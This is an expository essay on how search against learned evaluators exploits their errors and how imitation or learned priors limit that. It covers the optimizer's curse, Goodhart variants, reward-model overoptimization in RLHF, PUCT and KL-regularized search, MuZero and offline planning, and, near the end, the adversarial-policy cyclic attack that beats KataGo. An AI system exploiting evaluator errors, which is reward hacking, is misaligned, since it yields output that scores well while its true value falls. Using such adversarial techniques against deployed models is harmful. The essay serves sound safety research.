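# Learned Action Priors as a Limit on Search That Exploits Evaluator Errors

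## Why search finds an evaluator's mistakes, and how a prior might prevent it

Many AI systems decide what to do by considering a large number of possible actions and favouring those that a scoring function rates highly. In modern systems this function is usually a neural network fitted to data, and some of its scores are wrong. A search for high scores tends to find actions that the network overrates. One common protection is to start the search from the predictions of a second learned model, which estimates what a person or an earlier version of the system would probably do, and to keep the search near those predictions. Whether this works depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

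### Evaluator, search and prior

An evaluator is a learned function that scores states, actions or outputs. Its error on an action is the score minus the action's true value, so a positive error means the evaluator overrates the action. Search is any procedure that moves probability toward highly scored actions, whether by looking ahead, drawing many samples and keeping the best, or training. The prior is the learned distribution over actions that search starts from. An imitation prior is one trained to predict what people do.

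In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can check every line of play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion 5 games to 0, used neural networks to reduce the search. One network, the prior, was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's move, and it was right 57% of the time on positions held back from training. Another network, the evaluator, estimated who would win from a given position. The search then explored possible continuations, at each step following the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus proportional to the prior's probability for that move (later versions of this rule are called PUCT). As a result, the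 search spent little time on a move that no expert would consider unless its estimated value was very high.

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero has the same parts but a different kind of prior. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of alternative chess rules, explains that the prior weighs candidate moves at a "first glance" of the board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained one network to output both the move probabilities and the value, using only games the program played against itself. An imitation prior brings in information from outside the system, whereas AlphaZero's prior predicts the results of its own search, which already relied on the evaluator.

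In language models, the "action" is usually a whole answer. A developer first trains a model to imitate answers written by people, and that model is the prior. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model, which is the evaluator, to predict which answer they will prefer. Search can mean training the language model further against the reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or sampling several answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

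Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such search affects quality. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller evaluators, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, which let them track both the evaluator's score and the "true" score. As search optimized more strongly, the evaluator's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. Exploitation is the last stage, in which search raises the evaluator's score while true value falls.

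### Why the top score selects for error

A score is true value plus error. If many options have similar true values, the top-ranked one probably ranks first because its error is large and positive, even if the evaluator is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, because picking this way favours overestimates.

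Their illustration, reproduced in the *Optimizer's curse* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, has three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent estimates that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the winner looks 0.85 better than it is on average. For the best of thirty such options the average is about 2.0, and for the best of a thousand it is about 3.2. The average rises because the search has more errors to choose from, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

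Expected disappointment shrinks as the real differences between the options grow, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, up from the 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

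People still don't avoid the curse, even though it is known. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler. All but two of the papers estimated the benefit of their decision rule with a method prone to the same error.

Still, noise of this sort is fairly mild. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Then, as Gao and colleagues show, each extra point of score brings a fixed fraction of a point in true value, namely the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The top-scored option disappoints, but it is still the best bet, and a Bayesian correction of the kind Smith and Winkler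 recommend, which pulls each estimate back toward the average, removes the disappointment. Under these assumptions harder search never lowers true value. (If some estimates are much noisier than others, the correction can change the ranking as well, since a high score on thin evidence counts for less.)

### Noise and regions of large error

So noise of this kind cannot explain a true score that peaks and then falls. A second mechanism can. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide up the failures that people file under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They count four kinds:

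- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. The optimizer's curse belongs here.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the measure.

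Selection alone can produce the first two, so they are the likely problems when a search runs against a fixed evaluator. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes of the extremal kind. The evaluator may be too simple, like a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve but is badly wrong further along. Or the world may behave differently under extreme conditions. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather can read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which they had seen cause this problem in other experiments. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and search will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

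They attribute most of the fall in their own curves to extremal error. They infer this by elimination, and acknowledge that noise that isn't normally distributed could also produce a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how, using the same model of a score as the sum of goal and discrepancy. The harm stays weak when discrepancies are normally distributed. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, enormous errors are rare but still common enough that, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. For a search, a few scattered huge errors are about as bad as one large region of error.

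Search against a learned evaluator can fail completely, as Bakshi and Bose (2026) show in *Goodhart in the Planner* with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. The prior was a policy cloned from demonstrations, which opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. At each step the planner generated 256 noisy variations on the cloned policy's plan, scored them with a reward model learned from preference labels, and acted on an average weighted toward the high-scoring plans. With a perfect scorer, this search beat the cloned policy. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, even though that scorer was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, the best of any they trained.

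Both mechanisms seem to be at work in the drawer task. With 500 synthetic labels, harder search raised the scorer's estimate of the robot's executed behaviour while the true return fell, and in one recorded episode the arm parked in a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover. Bakshi and Bose read this as extremal error. With human labels, that estimate fell too. They read this as the optimizer's curse in a loop, in which the planner keeps choosing plans that look good at planning time but no longer look good once it plans again. They call both readings interpretations. If the second is right, ordinary noise is more harmful in a system that decides again at every step than in a single choice.

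### A running example

A toy case illustrates the rest of the argument with numbers. A system must choose one action from a very large set. The evaluator scores all but one of the actions correctly, and under the prior those scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator scores the remaining action 10, but its true value is −100. The prior gives that action a probability of 1 in 10,000.

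Sampling an action from the prior gives an expected value of 0.9999 × 0.5 − 0.0001 × 100, or about 0.49. The misjudged action lowers this average by only about 0.01 because the prior almost never selects it. Choosing the action with the highest score yields −100, whereas with a flawless evaluator it would have yielded an ordinary action worth nearly 1.

The usual checks would give little warning of this flaw. The evaluator's error on the misjudged action is 10 − (−100) = 110, but its average error under the prior is only 0.011. A test on 1,000 actions drawn from the prior would miss the misjudged action about nine times in ten.

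### Measuring how far search has moved

Write q(a) for the probability that the prior gives to action a, and p(a) for the probability of the same action after search. The density ratio is

w(a) = p(a) / q(a),

that is, how many times more probable search has made the action. It matters because of a simple identity. If e(a) is the evaluator's error, the average error after search is

Σ p(a) e(a) = Σ q(a) w(a) e(a).

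Search multiplies each action's contribution to the average error by that action's density ratio. In the running example, maximization gives the misjudged action a ratio of 10,000, which exactly cancels its rarity, raising the average error from 0.011 to 110.

A density ratio belongs to a single action. To say how far a whole distribution has moved, people mostly use one of two summaries. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the searched distribution:

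KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln w(a).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A reversed form, KL(q‖p), takes the average under the prior instead, of the logarithm of q(a)/p(a), and becomes infinite if search gives zero probability to anything the prior allows. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the prior:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(a) (w(a) − 1)².

All of these are zero when search has changed nothing.

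A mild search might raise the probability of the misjudged action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and leave the ordinary actions in the same proportions to one another. The density ratio is then 100 for the misjudged action and about 0.990 for the others. The KL divergence is 0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln 0.990, or about 0.036 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.98, which is 0.0001 × 99² plus a negligible term for the ordinary actions.

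| | Probability of the misjudged action | Its density ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Mild search | 0.01 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.98 | −0.5 |
| Maximization | 1 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 9,999 | −100 |

Large ratios raise chi-squared much more than KL, because chi-squared squares the ratio while KL takes its logarithm. From the mild search to full maximization, KL grows about 250-fold and chi-squared about 10,000-fold.

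### The argument for the prior, in four premises

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, offers the intuition that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard produces outputs that are no longer typical. It compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Getting from that intuition to the claim that a prior makes a system safer requires four premises.

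1. The evaluator errs less on actions the prior favours.
2. Search stays close enough to the prior that it does not greatly amplify the errors.
3. Behaving as the prior does is acceptable.
4. The protection survives long action sequences and repeated training.

The argument for the first premise, that the evaluator's errors fall where the prior's probability is low, depends on where evaluators get their data. Gao and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons between answers that the policy had written, so its training data included many answers that are likely under the prior and few that are unlikely. The running example satisfies the premise by construction, because its one error is on a very rare action. In a real system, the premise is an empirical claim about two learned models, and the mathematics does not guarantee it.

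The first premise doesn't help without the second, as maximization in the running example shows. Designers can limit search in several ways, though these don't all limit the same quantity. They can use a KL penalty in language-model training, best-of-n sampling with a modest n, the prior's bonus in tree search, or a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scored share of the prior's actions (Jessica Taylor's proposal, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015)).

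The third premise is that the prior performs acceptably, because a system that stays near the prior will behave like it. In the running example the prior does, at a value of 0.49 per decision. If the people an imitation prior learned from had chosen the misjudged action one time in ten, the prior would be worth about −9.5 per decision, and a search that never left it would do just as badly.

The example involves one choice from a fixed prior. Real systems make many choices in a row, and density ratios multiply along a sequence, so small departures at each step can add up to a large one. The prior can also change. AlphaZero's training adjusts the prior to match the results of search, and the next round of search starts from the adjusted prior.

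If all four premises hold, most of the gain in score from search is a gain in true value. Expected true value after search equals expected score minus average error, and the first two premises keep the average error small. In the running example, capping the density ratio at 2 limits the average error after search to at most 2 × 0.011 = 0.022. A search that doubles the probability of the better-scored half of the actions and drops the rest takes the misjudged action 2 times in 10,000 and has an average true value of about 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the prior. The third premise makes 0.49 an acceptable starting point, and the fourth extends the result from one decision to a working system.

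This guarantee is only of improvement over the prior, and the result can fall well short of the best action available. How well a capped search can do depends on coverage, the probability the prior gives to the truly good actions. An excellent action that people almost never take has a high score and a low prior probability, just like the misjudged action, so the cap limits how far the search can favor either.

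## The prior inside tree search

AlphaGo and its successors choose a move by running many simulations, each of which extends one line of play by a step. Only the prior's bonus keeps this search near the prior, so the second premise depends on that bonus in tree search. The bonus fades as the search runs longer.

### One simulation, step by step

The search builds a tree of positions with the current position at its root. For each legal move a in a position it stores three numbers: the prior's probability q(a), the count n(a) of simulations that have gone through the move, and the average value V(a) that those simulations brought back (most papers write Q for this value). Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give pseudocode for a simulation of the AlphaZero kind, which runs as follows:

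1. Starting at the root, the search takes the move with the highest score, goes to the resulting position, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree. The neural network supplies a value for the position and a prior probability for each move there. If the game is over, the actual result replaces the network's value.
3. The search carries the value back up the path to the root, with its sign set for whichever player is choosing, and updates V and n for every move along the way.

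The score in the first step is the PUCT rule,

score(a) = V(a) + c · q(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position. The first term comes from the evaluator and favors moves that have looked good so far. Everything after the plus sign is the bonus. It is proportional to the prior, so a move with a probability of 0.1 starts with a hundred times the bonus of a move with 0.001. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, because of the 1 + n(a) underneath, and it grows slowly with √N for a move that the search keeps neglecting. The constant c sets the size of the bonus relative to the value.

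AlphaGo's version also averaged the value network's estimate of a new position with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. When the simulations ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. The visit shares p(a) = n(a)/N are therefore the searched distribution, and a move's density ratio is its visit share divided by its prior probability.

Silver and colleagues write that the rule at first favors moves with a high prior and few visits, and eventually favors moves with a high value. Their stated purpose for the prior was to narrow the search to a manageable number of moves. A designer who uses it to protect against the evaluator's mistakes is relying on a side effect.

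### Human-trained and self-trained priors

AlphaGo's developers had two candidates for the prior. One network was trained to imitate human experts, and the other started as a copy of it and improved by reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself. Without search, the second network won more than 80% of games against the first, but Silver and colleagues found that the first worked better inside the search. Their explanation, which they qualified with "presumably", is that people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, still reports this explanation as speculation.

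By contrast, a value network fitted to games played by the stronger, reinforcement-learned policy was a better evaluator than one derived from the human-trained policy. So AlphaGo combined a human-trained prior with an evaluator that had learned from the other policy's games. If a prior helped mainly by keeping the search where the evaluator had the most data, the reinforcement-learned policy should have been the better prior. In Go, the prior's breadth seems to have mattered more. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives the comparison of priors in one sentence, without numbers.

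Later systems, starting with AlphaGo Zero (2017), dropped the human games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero as already having the single network that AlphaZero kept. Training without human games weakens the protection because AlphaZero's prior learns from searches that the evaluator guided. If the evaluator consistently overrates some kind of move, the prior will probably come to favor such moves too, whereas an imitation prior can still disagree with the evaluator.

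### What the visit counts optimize

The PUCT rule began as a handcrafted heuristic. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The visit shares track the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(a) V(a) − λ KL(q‖p),

which is the expected value of the chosen move minus a penalty for leaving the prior. The penalty uses the reversed KL divergence, and its weight is

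λ = c√N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of legal moves.

Frankston and Howard give a short derivation. Drop the 1 from the denominator of the bonus, and the PUCT score becomes V(a) + λ q(a)/p(a), with λ simplified to c/√N. This is exactly the derivative of the objective with respect to p(a). So each simulation goes to the move where a little more probability would raise the objective fastest. The extra visit lowers that move's bonus, and over time the scores of all the moves approach a common value u. Setting every score equal to u gives the solution

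p(a) = λ q(a) / (u − V(a)),

and dividing by q(a) gives the density ratio, w(a) = λ / (u − V(a)).

Grill and colleagues prove that if the values stay fixed, each move's share of visits, counting one extra visit per move, differs from the exact solution by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. With 20 moves and 1,000 simulations, the difference is under two percentage points.

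As for the second premise, the formula does not cap a move's density ratio, which can rise until that move has all the visits. The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because the reversed form averages under the prior and so mostly penalizes the search for abandoning moves that the prior favors. It adds little further penalty when the search moves the freed probability onto one move that the prior rates as very unlikely.

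The weight λ also falls roughly as 1/√N once N is well above the number of moves, so a hundred times as many simulations cut it to about a tenth. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant, GumbelMCTS, which multiplies the prior by the exponential of β times the value, where β grows in proportion to the visits of the most-visited move. This corresponds to an ordinary KL penalty with weight 1/β. When one move takes most of the visits, that weight falls even faster, about as 1/N.

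The objective also uses V, the search's estimate, in place of the true value. Oren and colleagues point out that improving the objective with approximate values does not by itself guarantee an improvement in true value. They add that a neural network's errors are neither independent nor unbiased, and that evaluating the same line of play again repeats the same error.

### A misjudged move

Suppose c = 1.25 and a position has 20 legal moves. Nineteen have equal values and share 0.999 of the prior probability. The remaining move has a prior probability of 0.001. It is no better than the others, but the evaluator overestimates its value by 0.1 whenever the search tries it, and further search does not correct the error. Until the first try, the search assigns it the same value as the others.

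At first the prior keeps the search away from the misjudged move. The move gets its first visit only after about 990 simulations, when the other moves' bonuses have shrunk to the size of its own, so a search that stops at 800 never visits it. When values are equal, the number of simulations before a move's first visit is roughly one divided by its prior probability, regardless of the constant c.

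The prior's protection ends soon after the first visit, because the misjudged move's overrated value then outweighs every other move's bonus. The search therefore chooses that move at every simulation from about 990 to about 6,500. By about 1,040 simulations the move has more visits than any other, so the search would play it under AlphaGo's rule for the final choice.

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Visits to the misjudged move | Share of visits | Density ratio |
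|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | about 12 | 1% | 12 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | about 1,010 | 51% | 510 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | about 8,800 | 88% | 880 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | about 988,000 | 99% | 990 |

At 10,000 simulations, the ordinary KL divergence from the prior is about 5.7 nats, but the reversed divergence, which the search penalizes, is only about 2.1 nats.

Some design details change these numbers but not the pattern. MuZero, a later system in the same family, lets c grow slowly with the number of visits, which would lower the last two shares to about 84% and 95%. The starting value of untried moves matters more. Frankston and Howard's pseudocode sets it to zero, and if the ordinary moves are worth 0.1, the search first visits the misjudged move only after more than 8,000 simulations.

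The variant that Grill and colleagues recommend would let an evaluator error affect the choice of move more abruptly. It acts on the exact solution of the objective instead of the visit counts, and they list as an advantage that the solution responds at once when the search discovers a promising position. In the example, it would give the misjudged move a probability of about 61% at 1,000 simulations, when the visit counts give it 1%. The variant outperformed AlphaZero's rule in their experiments, most clearly with few simulations, so the slow response of visit counts is usually a disadvantage, although it delays the switch to an overrated move.

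The harshest assumption in the example is that further search never corrects the value. In chess and Go, the program knows the rules exactly, so simulations that go through a bad move explore the opponent's replies, and a strong reply lowers the move's value. But PUCT also selects the opponent's replies. If the refutation is one of 20 replies and also has a prior probability of 0.001, the search first tries it after about 990 visits to that position, or about 2,000 simulations in total. The low prior on the bad move delays the mistake by about 1,000 simulations, just as it would delay a truly excellent move, and the low prior on the refutation delays the discovery of the mistake by about another 1,000.

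### Do evaluators err less where the prior is high?

The example assumed that the error was on a move the prior rates as unlikely. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests something close to this assumption. AlphaZero has the rules of its game, so a simulated move always leads to the right position. MuZero also has to learn a model of its environment, which takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and an internal summary of the next state. Errors can enter at every step of a simulation. The model acts as an evaluator here because it scores a sequence of actions by the rewards it predicts.

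They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 in a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 in the Atari game Breakout. They then listed every possible action sequence from states the agents had reached in their own play, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. For each sequence, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the actual total in the environment, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them.

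The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training examined, and this pattern seemed to grow clearer as training went on. This directly supports the first premise in this setting.

MuZero's prior matches its model's training data because the model learns from the agent's own behavior and the prior learns to predict that behavior. An imitation prior built from human data is not guaranteed to match the evaluator's training data if the evaluator learned from something else. Even when they match, the evaluator can still be wrong about likely actions, as attacks on strong Go programs have shown.

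Evaluator errors can also limit how much search improves the policy. He et al. used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A model that misjudges better policies gives the search little help in finding them, so the region where the evaluator is reliable may exclude many of the policies the search is meant to find.

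They then tested whether the prior protects the search from the model's errors. They ran tree search with both the learned model and the true environment, using either MuZero's prior or a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. They call search with the uniform prior free search. If MuZero's prior only saves time, it should help about equally under both models, and its advantage should shrink as the number of simulations grows. If it also steers the search away from the learned model's errors, it should help more under that model, and the advantage should remain as simulations increase.

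| | Free search, learned model | Search with the prior, learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, far below free search with the true model | Improves on the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Improves on the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations but does not beat the prior alone |

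In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior made a bigger difference under the learned model than under the true one. This gap did not close quickly with more simulations, as expected if the prior protects the search from model errors. He et al. also examined searches in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Compared with the uniform prior, the learned prior led to simulated sequences with smaller prediction errors and visit shares that stayed closer to the prior.

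Breakout fits less well. Free search failed there too, but the prior's advantage was no larger under the learned model than under the true one, so the comparison does not suggest that the prior protects against errors in particular. Search with the prior also never beat the prior alone, so the safest policy in that experiment was not to search.

In their planning tests, He and colleagues also replaced MuZero's value network with random playouts inside the learned model, to isolate that model. The results therefore concern errors in predicted rewards and transitions, and a full system's value network might add errors or hide some. They measured the absolute size of errors, although a search that maximizes exploits only overestimates. Unlikely sequences in Lunar Lander probably include many crashes, and large, sudden penalties may be hard to predict for reasons other than scarce data.

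### Planning from fixed data

An agent that keeps acting in its environment has some chance to correct its evaluator, because when it tries an overrated action, the bad result enters the training data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log of past behavior, so its evaluator's errors about behavior outside the log go uncorrected.

MuZero Unplugged, the offline version of MuZero, uses the same tree search, including the prior bonus. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argue that the bonus is not enough, because deep search leads to imagined states unlike anything in the logged data. The predictions of reward, value and next state are all unreliable there, and each step builds on the errors of the one before.

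Their alternative, ROSMO, looks ahead a single step. For each action, the model predicts the reward and the value of the next state, and subtracting the value of the current state gives the action's estimated advantage. The new policy target is

p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(advantage(a)).

This solves an optimization problem with an ordinary KL penalty, whose weight stays at 1 regardless of computing time. An action overrated by 0.1 becomes about 10% more probable in one such update, compared with 880 times more probable in the tree search above, although updates repeat over training and the prior moves with them. Another term in the training objective trains the policy to imitate logged actions whose estimated advantage is positive.

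On 12 Atari games, Liu and colleagues report a normalized score of 194% for ROSMO and 151% for MuZero Unplugged, where 100% is the level of the agent that collected the data. ROSMO reached 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged needed 17.8 hours on the same hardware. In smaller environments, MuZero Unplugged did worse as the dataset shrank and performed poorly when trained on 1% of the data, while ROSMO's performance dropped much less.

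These comparisons change the search depth and the way the policy target is computed, and they also add an imitation term. Another experiment tests search more directly. MuZero Unplugged failed to learn with few simulations. It also performed poorly with many simulations and a deep search, but limiting the depth removed much of the problem. This is good evidence that depth harmed performance, because the prior, the model and the data stayed the same.

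Liu and colleagues also tested noisy data, in the simple game Catch, by replacing some of the logged agent's actions with random ones.

| Share of random actions | MuZero Unplugged | ROSMO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Part of this gap may have little to do with rare actions. MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent chance. A deep search relies on that prediction repeatedly, while one-step look-ahead uses it only once. But when data were scarce, one-step look-ahead did not do well enough without ROSMO's imitation term.

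### Searching near human play

With an imitation prior, the penalty in tree search can also keep the program's play recognizably human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in chess and Go in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their chess priors were the Maia networks, which imitate online players of a given rating, and their Go prior came from professional games. They ran 50 simulations per move, varied c, and counted how often the program's top choice matched the human's.

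| Prior | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the programs better at predicting people's moves, presumably because people also look ahead, and stronger players do so more. With c at 0.5, the search relied more on the evaluator and predicted people less accurately than the prior alone. At some settings, the searching program won more than 90% of games against its own prior and still predicted people better than the prior did. So, at least near the prior, a program can move away from it and become stronger without becoming worse at predicting people.

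These settings are for searches of 50 simulations. At that budget, Grill and colleagues' formula gives a penalty weight of about 0.17 for c = 2 in a chess position with 35 legal moves. Keeping that weight at 10,000 simulations would require a c of about 17. If a developer tunes the prior's influence on a small simulation budget and then deploys with a large one, most of that influence disappears even though c hasn't changed.

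Jacob and colleagues made the penalty explicit for Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once. Their method, piKL, has each player maximize expected reward minus λ times the ordinary KL divergence from an imitation policy, with λ fixed in advance. They prove that the divergence ends up no larger than the upper bound on rewards divided by λ, however long the search runs. PUCT has no comparable guarantee. But piKL's bound is loose enough to allow serious errors. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the bound is 10 nats, while a policy that always chooses a misjudged action with prior probability 1 in 10,000 has a divergence of only 9.2 nats.

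In practice the penalty helped more than the bound guarantees. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation against imitation players. With λ = 0.001, it beat unpenalized search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. In games against a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the score, the best unpenalized search 31.3%, and the imitation policy 7.9%. The standard error was 0.7 points for both piKL and unpenalized search, so piKL's lead over unpenalized search could be partly luck.

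The experiment can't establish that this lead came from protection against evaluator error. Such protection is plausible because the evaluator was a value network trained on human games and should be most reliable near human play. But much of the pool had also learned from human games, and a player who follows human conventions may cooperate better with such opponents. The "unpenalized" search also used the prior, because every search program considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from the most likely ones under the imitation policy. This cutoff had already removed the rare actions for which the evaluator's errors might have been worst.

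### Tracking uncertainty directly

A low prior probability is an indirect sign that the evaluator may be wrong about an action. The probability can be low because nobody has tried the action, or because the system tried it often and learned that it loses. The evaluator may be accurate in the second case, but the prior does not distinguish it from the first. A planner could instead estimate the evaluator's uncertainty about each action and use that estimate in the search.

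Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built such a planner. They warn that where a learned model is inaccurate, search may lead to arbitrarily bad actions. Their method attaches a variance to each predicted reward and to the value of each new position, which estimates how much the prediction could differ given the data so far. Each simulation carries these variances back up the tree together with the value. A move's uncertainty σ(a) is the average standard deviation over the simulations that went through it. Averaging the standard deviations gives an upper bound, which allows for the fact that all the simulations rely on the same networks and may share errors. The score becomes

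V(a) + β σ(a) + the usual prior bonus.

A positive β sends the search toward uncertain moves, which helps an agent explore, while a negative β makes the search avoid them. In the example of the misjudged move, if σ is 0.1 for that move and zero for the ordinary moves, β = −1 would exactly cancel the overrated value, and the move would keep a share of about 0.001 at any number of simulations. The penalty lasts because simulations add no data about the real environment and so give no reason to reduce σ, whereas the prior's bonus shrinks even when nothing has been learned.

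The experiments tested only exploration. In Deep Sea, a grid where only one sequence of moves leads to the reward, ordinary AlphaZero failed in every run except one at the smallest size, where its initial random data happened to include a success. The version with uncertainty solved grids of up to 50 by 50. It also learned faster than a version that used uncertainty without carrying it through the search. When the task was to write short programs in a minimal programming language, it found a correct program for the harder problem with far fewer samples than AlphaZero. Oren and colleagues propose the cautious version, with negative β, for offline learning, but they did not test it.

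Success at exploration shows that the estimates differ between familiar and new states, at least where visit counts are a sensible measure of novelty. To keep the search from exploiting evaluator errors, σ must also be large wherever the evaluator greatly overrates an action. The theory assumes that predicted rewards are right on average and that errors come from limited data. A network that has learned a systematic error from plentiful data has a small estimated variance despite its large error. If the prior was trained on that data too, it may give the bad move a high probability, and then neither the prior nor σ will keep the search from choosing it.

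## Blind spots shared by prior and evaluator in Go

The first premise, that the evaluator errs less on actions the prior favors, can fail when both learn from the same games. If those games lack some kind of position, neither has the data to judge it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has this weakness. Like AlphaZero, it uses a single neural network, trained on self-play games, as both prior and evaluator.

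### The cyclic attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) shows that a program that loses to human amateurs can beat KataGo almost every time. This adversary builds a small living group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones eventually join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to its stones, while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring, too late to save it.

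Wang and colleagues trained the adversary from random weights using much the same method that produced KataGo, with two changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo without search and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

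The first adversary won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the training against this version. The second run produced the cyclic attack, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate, defended KataGo | Adversary's win rate, undefended KataGo |
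|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | not tested | 82% |
| 10 million visits | not tested | 72% |

A visit is one simulation, and the adversary used only 600 per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The rates in the last two rows are rough because they come from only 50 games each. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a co-author of the paper, learned the attack from the game records and beat KataGo without computer help.

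The row without search matters most for the first premise, because there KataGo plays directly from its prior. It fell into the trap in every game, so the prior alone is enough to produce the error. A cap on the density ratio would not help, because the losing moves are already probable under the prior.

### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave his explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points. An easy way for such a network to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the count it receives from one neighbor and pass the total to the next. This works on a group that branches like a tree, but on a large ring the count can travel around and include the same liberties again, so the group looks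 safer than it is.

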